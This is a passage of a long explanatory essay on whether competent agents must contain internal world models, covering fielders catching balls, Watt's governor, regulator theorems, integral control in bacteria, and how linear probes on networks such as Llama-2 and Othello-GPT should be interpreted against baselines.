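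A search for an internal representation of the landing point could also appear to succeed. At the moment of launch, a stationary fielder at distance D from the batter sees the tangent of the ball's elevation angle accelerate at −g·d/D², where d is how far in front of the fielder the ball will land. If the fielder starts every trial 50 metres away, this signal is exactly proportional to d, so a linear probe could read the landing point from it without error. If the fielder instead starts 25 metres away, the ratio changes, and the same probe will output 20 metres for a ball that lands 5 metres in front, even though the fielder will still catch it.

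Once the fielder is running well, the acceleration stays near zero on every trial, wherever the ball is going, so the error signal carries almost no information about the landing point. The data-processing inequality implies that the information must still be somewhere, and much of it is now in the fielder's position and running speed. Like Cummins's directions, these lead to the right place only in combination with something external, in this case a ball that is still in the air.

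A researcher who looked only for the landing point might conclude that the fielder has no relevant internal representation, or credit the fielder with the wrong one. It helps to work out which variables could guide the catch before deciding what to look for.

### A steam engine and a robot without a map

The fielder at least seems to represent something. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a system can regulate its behaviour well without any representations. His example was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed as its load changes. The engine turns a vertical spindle that has two weighted arms hinged to it. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. When the engine slows, the arms drop and open the valve.

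Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and then adjusts the valve. Watt's governor does none of this in separate steps. In the simplest version, with arms of length l and a spindle turning at ω radians per second, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical for which

cos θ = g/(l·ω²)

At a steady speed, the angle of the governor's arms corresponds exactly to the engine's speed. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind, and the angle and the speed always affect each other. Van Gelder thought "representation" was too crude a word for this relationship, and that the equations of motion explain the governor better without it.

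The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. The valve has to respond to the speed but can't detect it directly, so engineers added the arms, whose angle stands in for it. Bechtel seems to be right, because the governor works only if the angle carries information about the speed. If someone lifted the arms by hand, the valve would close and the engine would slow down, just as if it had been running too fast. The lag doesn't count against this, since a slow thermometer still indicates temperature, and it means that the angle can misrepresent the speed.

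Van Gelder's example is still useful because the representation is a mechanical angle, with nothing like a symbol or a calculation, and someone who expected to find a stored number would miss it. The desired speed, by contrast, is inexplicit information, because it depends on how the engineer has adjusted the linkage and no moving part represents it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar argument by building robots. From the mid-1980s, his laboratory built them from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors, with no central map or plan. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look again doesn't need to keep a description up to date. One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting drinks cans. After Herbert had lined itself up with a can, its arm began to move when the arm's controller detected that the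 wheels had stopped. The part that found cans sent the controller no message. The hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between the fingers.

So information that a can was in front of the arm guided its movement, even though the arm's controller had no state devoted to cans. Stationary wheels were a sufficient signal because of how the rest of the robot behaved. If someone had held the wheels still in an empty corridor, the arm would presumably have reached out with no can there. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can still interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment, though those beliefs may be trivial.

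### Hunting insects

Small predatory flies catch other insects in mid-air, and a rule much like the fielder's can explain how. If the direction from hunter to prey stays fixed while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. The hunter can therefore steer by turning at a rate proportional to how fast that direction rotates. Engineers call this proportional navigation, and most modern missiles use it. The hunter doesn't need to know the prey's size, distance or speed, or where the two will meet.

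For *Interception by two predatory fly species*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) filmed the robber fly *Holcocephala* and the killer fly *Coenosia* at 1,000 frames per second as they chased beads and fruit flies. *Holcocephala* turned about three times as fast as the direction to its target rotated, after a delay of 28 milliseconds, and *Coenosia* turned about one and a half times as fast, after 18 milliseconds. Simulated flies that followed this rule stayed, on average, within 4 to 8 millimetres of the real flight paths.

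Dragonflies seem to need more than this. In a 2015 *Nature* study, Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues attached reflective markers to dragonflies and recorded them chasing fruit flies or a bead on a pulley. According to HHMI, which runs their laboratory, the dragonflies often turned while the prey was holding its course, to line themselves up with the prey's flight path and attack from below. A rule that responds only to the prey's movements does not explain these turns.

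The head movements were even stronger evidence of prediction. When a dragonfly turns its body, the image of the prey would sweep across its eyes if its head didn't move to compensate. The head turned to keep the image centred, too quickly to be reacting to the sweep. The researchers concluded that the dragonfly predicts how its own turn and the prey's expected movement will shift the image. It then needs vision only to correct for what the prediction missed.

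Fabian and colleagues accept that dragonflies use prediction to keep their eyes on the prey, but urge caution about concluding that they also use it to steer. Proportional navigation, a simple interception rule meant to keep the direction to the prey fixed, describes killer flies' flights well even though that direction changes. The flies attack from so close that it swings round faster than they can correct it. Dragonflies could therefore be following a similar rule, even though the dragonfly study reported that the direction did not stay fixed. This makes their head movements better evidence of prediction than their flight paths.

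To keep the prey centred, the dragonfly must predict how the prey's image will move over the next fraction of a second, but it does not need a state that stands for the point of capture. The mechanism might be simple. A copy of the command that turns the body, sent to the neck muscles with the direction reversed, would provide much of the prediction. This copy would still count as a representation, because it would carry information about a movement that has not happened yet and the dragonfly would use it for that reason.

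Delays in the nervous system are a common argument for internal prediction, because signals are out of date by the time they arrive. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, disputes this for reaching movements, using models that stay stable despite the delays and have no internal prediction. It is harder to explain without internal prediction why people act before an event. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* reports that people chasing an opponent sometimes changed direction before they could have perceived the opponent turning, and sometimes when the opponent did not turn at all.

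### Features that are absent, possible or diverse

The fielder's rule works because the light reaching the eye contains a quantity that the fielder can keep steady to reach the ball. In Clark and Toribio's "representation-hungry" problems, we shouldn't expect to find such a quantity. Some involve things that are absent, like a ball that has gone behind a stand, or merely possible, like the position that would result from a chess move. Others involve things that are present but physically diverse. One person's belongings, for example, might include a hat, a house and a horse, which share nothing that a simple sensor could respond to.

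Experimenters can test this by taking away the input, which should make behaviour depend more on what the system has stored. Aguado and López-Moliner's results fit this prediction. While the ball was visible, their volunteers' running paths suggested that Earth's normal gravity had a weight of about 0.19 in their estimates, with the rest on the simulated gravity. When the volunteers judged the moment of arrival after the ball had vanished, the weight on normal gravity was nearer 0.5. Similarly, when Maja Matarić, in Brooks's own laboratory, wanted a robot called Toto to return to places it could no longer see, she gave it a way to build a map of landmarks.

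Critics can reply that when an input is missing, information must persist, but not necessarily as a representation of the missing thing. Suppose the ball in the worked example disappears after two seconds. A fielder who keeps jogging at 1.67 metres per second will still reach the landing point on time, because the required speed never changes. The running speed preserves the information without anything that stands for the landing point. Information can also persist outside the system. Someone who leaves an umbrella by the door at night needn't remember the forecast in the morning. Clark and Toribio's argument is therefore strongest where the absent feature has to guide many different actions. For example, a steady jog would not help a fielder who must also tell a team-mate where the ball will fall.

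Features whose instances have little physically in common raise a different difficulty. A huge number of Othello move lists leave a black disc on a given square, and no simple pattern in the text is common to them all. The input contains all the necessary information, but Othello-GPT has to treat these very different lists alike. One internal state per square would be enough for this, and a bag of heuristics, each covering some of the lists, might be too.

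## Theorems that link competence to a model of the world

The fielder and the robot show that a system can do one job without one particular representation. A system that can do many different jobs might still need to model its surroundings, and since 1970 several researchers have tried to prove similar claims. In their proofs, "model" means quite different things, most of which need not be states inside the system.

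### Good regulators

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anything that controls a complex system has to model it. In their set-up, a system produces an event S, a regulator produces an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. At an airport, S might include each aircraft's position and remaining fuel, while R is what happens in the control tower. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of Z, so that the outcome varies as little as possible.

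Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event with the same action, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Suppose a regulator's responses to the same event sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could then favour whichever outcome is already more common overall, which would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy. An optimal regulator's entropy can't be lowered further, so all its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. Varying the response therefore gains nothing, and the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one.

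Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because the function h maps the system's events to the regulator's actions. They concluded that a brain that is good at keeping its owner alive must form models of its environment. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

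A regulator can be optimal and count as a model even when its actions carry no information about the system. Let the system's event S and the regulator's action R each be 0, 1 or 2, and let the outcome Z be the remainder after dividing S + R by 3. A regulator that answers 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 2 and 1 keeps Z at 0, and anyone who sees its action can tell what the system did. If Z simply equals R instead, a regulator that always plays 0 is optimal and could hardly be simpler. The function h then sends every event to 0, which still counts as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), which extends the result to regulators that see only part of the system, accepts that a constant response can qualify as good. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a heating system that keeps every room at exactly 50°C gets a perfect score even though the rooms are far too hot.

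Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator the event S as its input, so a device that just copied its input would count as a model. If the regulator has to work from some evidence X instead, we can conclude only that it behaves as if it first worked out how probable each event is and then acted on those probabilities alone. It might arrive at the same actions in some other way. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls such results behavioural because they restrict how outputs depend on inputs, but not the internal structure that connects them.

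### When the question comes later

Wentworth's own theorem does constrain what the regulator stores internally. Suppose someone reads a weather forecast in the morning and in the afternoon can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. If the ticket always costs 50p, they need only remember whether rain is more likely than not. But if it could cost anything up to £1, they have to remember the probability itself, because even 0.61 and 0.62 call for different decisions at some prices. They can forget everything else about the forecast, such as its wording.

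In general, the regulator receives evidence X, stores something about it, M, and later receives a second input Y, which determines what game it is playing. Wentworth makes three assumptions:

- The regulator acts optimally.
- M contains as little information as optimal action allows.
- The games are varied enough that any two different probability distributions over S call for different actions in at least one of them.

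Two pieces of evidence then produce the same M exactly when they imply the same probability distribution over the system's states. M must distinguish evidence that implies different distributions, because confusing them would lead to worse results in some game, and it has no spare capacity to distinguish anything else. So M encodes the probabilities of S given X, and can reasonably be called a model.

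This explains why an umbrella by the door can replace a memory of the forecast. Only one decision depended on the forecast, and the person had already made it when they put the umbrella there. It also supports Clark and Toribio's idea that the need for representation grows when an absent feature has to guide many different actions.

The assumptions of Wentworth's theorem fit a transformer badly, though. A transformer doesn't have to summarise the early part of a text before the question appears, because attention can go back to the earlier positions afterwards. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also implies that a transformer's activations normally discard no information, whereas Wentworth's theorem assumes minimal storage. A recurrent network is closer to Wentworth's set-up because it carries a state of fixed size from each step to the next, but training doesn't guarantee that the network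 is optimal or that it stores no more than it needs. Even if both were true, the theorem wouldn't specify how the network encodes the probabilities. The network could scramble them in any reversible way, and a linear probe might then fail to read them.

### Heaters and bacteria that keep a running total

Conant and Ashby thought poorly of regulators that respond only after an error has occurred, arguing that they always let some variation through. They contrasted these with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The cow's skin detects the cold and its body reacts before the blood has cooled, so its brain temperature rises without first falling. Their argument is right about brief errors, but engineers can make a regulator that responds only to errors remove lasting ones completely.

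Suppose it is 10°C outside and a room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. Keeping the room at 20°C takes one kilowatt. If a heater supplies half a kilowatt for every degree the room is below 20°C, the room will settle at about 18.3°C, because at 20°C the heater would supply nothing. Suppose instead that the heater's power depends on a running total of past errors, where the error is how far the room is below 20°C. The total grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm, so if the room settles at all, it settles at exactly 20°C. Engineers call this integral control.

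Once the room has settled, the running total supplies one kilowatt when it is 10°C outside and two kilowatts when it is freezing. The total therefore carries information about the weather, although the heater has no outdoor thermometer. But opening a window would raise the total just as a colder day would. The total represents how much heat the room needs, and a researcher who interpreted it as the outdoor temperature would be making the same mistake as one who interpreted the fielder's error signal as the landing point.

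In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more general result, now known as the internal model principle. If a feedback controller keeps a variable exactly on target despite a certain pattern of disturbance, and still does so after small changes in the system it controls, then it must contain a part that can generate the same pattern by itself. Against a constant disturbance it needs something that can hold a constant value, such as a running total, and against a steady vibration it needs something that oscillates at the same frequency. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* points out that a controller for a linear system only needs to model the parts of the signal that matter for driving the error to zero.

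Bacteria use integral control too. *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. When it senses more of a nutrient, it tumbles less often and so keeps going the same way. According to *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025), its tumbling then adapts over the next few minutes, even if the nutrient stays at the new level, which lets the cell respond accurately to further changes. The running total is the number of methyl groups, small chemical tags, on the receptors that sense the nutrient. In a simple model, one enzyme adds tags at a steady rate and another removes them only from active receptors. The number of tags therefore stops changing only when the receptors' activity returns to the level at which the two rates match, whatever the nutrient concentration.

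A return to the usual rate of tumbling isn't enough to establish this mechanism, because systems can also adapt by an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which a stimulus pushes the output up by one route and down by another (*Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination*). The better evidence is that adaptation stays precise despite dramatic changes in the amounts of the proteins involved and in how fast they react, which integral feedback explains. Yi, Huang and colleagues recount the earlier theory and experiments that had shown this robustness in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000).

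The internal model principle constrains a system's internals more than Conant and Ashby's theorem does, because it requires a component with particular dynamics. By Yetman's conditions, the methyl groups probably represent the nutrient level to which the cell has adapted. But as a model of how the world changes, they amount to the assumption that it stays the same. The cell's usual rate of tumbling is inexplicit information, like the desired speed of Watt's governor, because it depends on the rates of the two enzymes and no separate state records it.

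### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo and colleagues need far weaker assumptions, because they change what it means to have a model. Take a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature falls to 20°C, turns it off when the temperature reaches 22°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. Immediately after each reading, the possible combinations are:

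| Heater | Temperature |
|---|---|
| On | 20°C or 21°C |
| Off | 21°C or 22°C |

An observer can treat this table as the thermostat's beliefs. While the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 20°C or 21°C. After another minute of heating, it should expect 21°C or 22°C. If the reading is 22°C, the thermostat turns the heater off. Its beliefs for "off" include both 22°C and 21°C, even though the reading has just ruled out 21°C. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget things in this way, as long as it never rules out the truth.

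Virgo and colleagues prove that this is always possible. They count a regulator as successful if its state and the environment's state together never leave some set of acceptable combinations. For each state of the regulator, the observer lists the environmental states that appear with it in the set. The theorem shows that these lists change as a consistent reasoner's beliefs would, given the regulator's actions and what it senses. The proof is short because the requirement that the pair never leaves the set is much the same as the requirement that the list for the regulator's current state always includes the environment's actual state.

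The beliefs depend on the observer's choices, however. A room at 19°C with the heater on would also recover, so the observer could equally add 19°C to the first row of the table. The theorem would still hold, but the same thermostat state would have a different content, and no measurement of the thermostat could show which table was right.

Virgo and colleagues' example of a trivial model is a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can say that it always believes the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Since its state never varies, the doorstop fails even step 2 of the inference. A detective who rules out suspects one at a time is at the other extreme, because the beliefs an observer attributes to the detective change with the evidence much as we would expect. The theorem applies equally to both. An interpretationist may be content with that, since the patterns that make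 the interpretation possible are real. But someone who wants to read beliefs from a system's internals can't learn from the theorem whether there are any to read.

### Recovering probabilities from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that recovers facts about the environment from an agent's choices. They want a result that doesn't depend on what an observer chooses to attribute to the agent. They point out that older theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, can fit beliefs and desires to an agent's choices without showing that it has learned anything true. Even an agent that acts completely at random may fit some set of beliefs. They see their theorem as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a model.

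The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here means an estimate of all these probabilities, so it predicts how the environment changes rather than recording its current state.

The agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in any sequence. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action for every goal and every history of events so far. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Theorem 1 then says that the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each P, with

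|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here are some values:

| P | δ | n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

Making the goals about four times as long halves the error. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must reflect the probabilities accurately if it achieves that rate on long enough goals. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability itself, so an agent can be very competent and still have no information about some rare events.

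In the proof, the agent faces a kind of bet. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3. A researcher asks the agent to step left or right, then pull the lever 100 times. The agent succeeds if it stepped left and the hatch opens at most k times, or if it stepped right and the hatch opens more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the hatch opens, so only its first step matters. If k is 10, the hatch will almost certainly open more than 10 times, so a competent agent steps right. If k is 60, it steps left.

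The researcher raises k one at a time and notes when the agent switches. An optimal agent switches at 30, the median number of openings, and the formula in the proof converts this to an estimate of 0.295. A worse agent may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be. The researcher then does the same for every other action, state and possible next state. Each pull adds two sub-goals, returning to the lever and getting a result, so 100 pulls plus the first step make a goal of depth 201.

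Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then recovered the probabilities with a simpler version of the method. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the method still worked well on average.

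The experiment is useful evidence that the method works on uneven agents, but not that agents develop models by themselves. Its agents learned an explicit model of the environment from experience and planned with it. The recovery method had no access to that model, but we already knew it was there. A test on agents without a built-in model would have been more informative.

Theorem 2 shows that the length of the goals matters. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover any information about the value of P from the optimal policy of a myopic agent, which only ever has to reach a goal in the next step. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is best, without knowing how good any of them is. For example, if all the actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so nobody could infer the probabilities from the agent's choices.

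The theorems don't conflict with the examples of the fielder, the bacterium and the can-collecting robot. Theorem 1 relies mainly on the assumption that an agent is competent at a wide range of long goals, and each of these does only one thing.

### Changed worlds, random agents and hidden states

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs less than this to pursue new goals in a fixed environment. For example, if a barometer falls whenever a storm is coming, an agent in an undisturbed world only needs to know how often the two go together. If someone may tamper with the barometer, the agent also needs to know that the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

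Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two restrictions from Theorem 1. The original agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes also allows random choices, but only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose a side of every bet would still achieve at least half the best success rate and would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, with the largest possible error rising from 0.05 to about 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 100 attempts.

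Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. An agent can choose between getting a result several times in a row and failing to get it several times in a row. Suppose the hatch opens with probability 0.3. An optimal agent will bet on one opening over four failures in a row (probability 0.24), but on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) over one opening. These two choices alone show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

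The other restriction was that the agent can see the state of the environment. Cifuentes proves the result without this restriction, so even an agent to which every state looks the same has to know how its world works. Cifuentes explains that the agent needs this knowledge only to decide which side of the bet to take. After the first step, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because the goals have no time limit and it will eventually come across the lever. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, an optimal agent in such a world might not need to know the probabilities at all.

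### From the policy to the activations

Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem supports the search for world models inside networks. They reason that because the policy is a function of the activations, anything encoded in the policy must also be in the activations. This is step 2 of the inference, applied to the agent's behaviour over many goals. This argument doesn't imply that any single internal state holds the model. The researcher found the probability of the hatch opening by comparing the agent's first steps on about a hundred goals, and each step shows only which side of one bet the agent prefers.

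An agent could make these choices by looking them up in a table that lists "left" or "right" for every value of k. The researcher would still recover the probability, 0.295, although the table doesn't list it and the agent never calculates it. The probability is inexplicit information, like the address in Cummins's directions.

A good reply to this is that no real agent could store an answer to every possible goal, because Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. The agent has to reuse something, and a set of probabilities is efficient to reuse. This is probably the best reason to expect an internal model in a very general agent, but it assumes limited storage, which Richens and colleagues do not.

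Even if the agent stores the probability, an ordinary probe could not find it. The hatch opens with the same probability on every run, so a researcher has no varying labels to train on, as with the chess program's rule about its queen. One could instead train a probe across many different actions and results, and test whether the activations indicate how likely each result is. But the theorem doesn't establish which layer would hold the probabilities, or whether a weighted sum of activations could recover them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't establish that the agent uses them to plan. They consider it an advantage that their method needs no access to activations, and warn that confirming a world model by intervention risks circular reasoning.

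The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. If an agent understands its environment well but plans badly, its choices are a poor guide to what it knows, though a probe might still find that knowledge. Richens and colleagues suggest a variation that recovers the agent's own model of the world, including any mistakes in it, by assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. This would be more useful for explaining the agent's errors, but it presupposes that the agent has a model.

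The more important gap for Othello-GPT is that these theorems concern how an environment changes. Richens and colleagues' agent can already see the current state, and Cifuentes's agent can ignore it and move at random. Neither has to work out the current state from past events, as a player given only a list of moves must. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT, and researchers have to look for one in its activations.

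## What a linear probe shows and what it does not

Researchers usually examine a network's activations with a linear probe, a tool Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2016. It is easy to train and takes little compute, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still includes it among the baselines for Google's Gemini models. But its scores are easy to misread, in ways that researchers have spent much of the past decade identifying.

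### Fitting a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They followed the standard procedure:

1. Collect examples and label them. Gurnee and Tegmark took the names of 39,585 places and the latitude and longitude of each.
2. Run each example through the model and save the activations. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, separately for every layer. In the smallest model, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
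3. Set some examples aside as a test set, and use the rest to find the weights that best predict the labels.
4. Keep those weights fixed and measure how well they predict the labels of the test set.

For activations a₁ to a_d, the probe's prediction is a weighted sum plus a constant:

predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + b

The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (true latitude − predicted latitude)² + λ·(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

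The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A second set of weights predicts longitude. For a yes-or-no feature, a similar procedure turns the weighted sum into a probability. Training the probe does not change the language model's weights.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than that guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. On places in the test set, R² was 0.88 for Llama-2 with 7 billion weights and 0.91 with 70 billion. The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

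### Why a weak probe is better

A small neural network could also serve as a probe and find patterns that a weighted sum misses. But researchers usually prefer a linear probe because it is weak, whereas a stronger probe may itself compute the feature. The parts of a transformer that read the residual stream begin by taking weighted sums of it, so the next layer could directly use any feature that a linear probe can recover.

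In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can do by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 possible tags. Then they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

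| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and by more than 21 points at memorising random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. It also often mistagged "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network itself combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name.

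Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel and colleagues objected that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in a control task, so the best strategy is memorisation and the task is not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. That would make it the least selective method in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe scores worse if it needs a lot of effort to learn the labels.

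The basic idea is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as a standard check. Researchers now design the control to test for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

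### Probing a network that has learned nothing

A selective probe can still get a high score from a network whose training contributed very little. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes this less surprising, since random weights can preserve all the information in the input. The selectivities were further apart, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

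*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. In the paper's rough equivalent, a simple probe on a version of BERT with random weights predicts better than chance whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews is positive or negative. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting how much better the trained network does.

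Sometimes a probe works about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses probes to predict the properties of 32,054 molecules from the activations of a network that designs drug molecules. On drug-likeness, the main property, the probe scores 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. On molecular size and weight, it scores marginally higher on the untrained copy. Training did change the network, since only the trained one can design good molecules, but these probes don't detect what changed.

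### Floors, ceilings and headroom

The untrained network does well because the input already contains a lot of clues. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to allow for such clues. The floor is the best score that a predictor can get from a simple description of the input, without using the model at all. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, which no probe can beat, by the data-processing inequality. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

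U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when a probe finds only what the simple description already provides, and 1 when the probe finds everything in the input. A negative U means the probe did worse than the simple description.

Two of Garg's results on scGPT, a model trained on the activity of genes in single cells, show why a probe's score should be compared with a baseline. Garg probed the model for how precisely a gene's average activity can be estimated from a set of cells. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. A predictor that used only how thoroughly the sequencing machine had sampled each cell reached 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. The ceiling was 0.97 on both, so the probe closed 57% of the gap between that predictor and the ceiling on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

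Garg also applied the method to Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of places. Many of the names include a location, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and spelling can hint at a language. To set the floor, Garg trained ordinary predictors on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name.

| Places | Floor | Probe, 7B / 70B | U, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
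| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

For the larger model and the whole world, U is (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 0.77. Spelling alone explains most of the variation in where places are, but the probes explain 63–77% of the rest for the world and the United States, so the model seems to be adding real geographical knowledge.

The New York result is much weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the spelling floor runs from 0.29 to 0.37, so the larger model does no better than spelling and the smaller one does worse. Gurnee and Tegmark found it encouraging that the largest model improved most on New York, and suggested that big enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. But names in New York often contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may simply make better use of them.

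These values of U are approximate. Nobody can measure the ceiling for places, because predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that isn't in the name, so Garg sets it to 1. This can only make a positive U too low. But someone may find a better way to predict location from spelling, which would raise the floor and lower U.

### A map or a list of countries

Even a large U doesn't establish that Llama-2 contains a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might have only a separate signal for each country. A probe could then assign each signal the latitude of the middle of its country. It would score well, but the geography would come from the labels rather than the model.

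Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on that country. They measured a place's error as the proportion of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as only weak evidence that the model encodes location, since the result could also come from signals for groups of countries. In New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing.

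Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reports an even harder test. When he trained probes on Llama-2-7B with whole continents left out, they predicted the missing coordinates worse than always guessing the average would have. He also calculated that guessing the average location for each place's country would give an R² of 0.96. This is higher than Llama-2's score, so the score by itself is no evidence that the model represents location more finely than by country.

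Barenholtz also tested Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's worry that counts of which words appear near each other already contain rough geographic information. He used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50–0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which identify the particular place, gave 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. If we take 0.79 as the baseline, Llama-2 closes only about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1.

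This floor tests something different from Garg's. The spelling floor tests what the model adds to the name, while the word-vector floor tests whether the model has learned anything beyond associations between words. A model trained only on text has to learn geography from such associations, so I wouldn't count every association against it.

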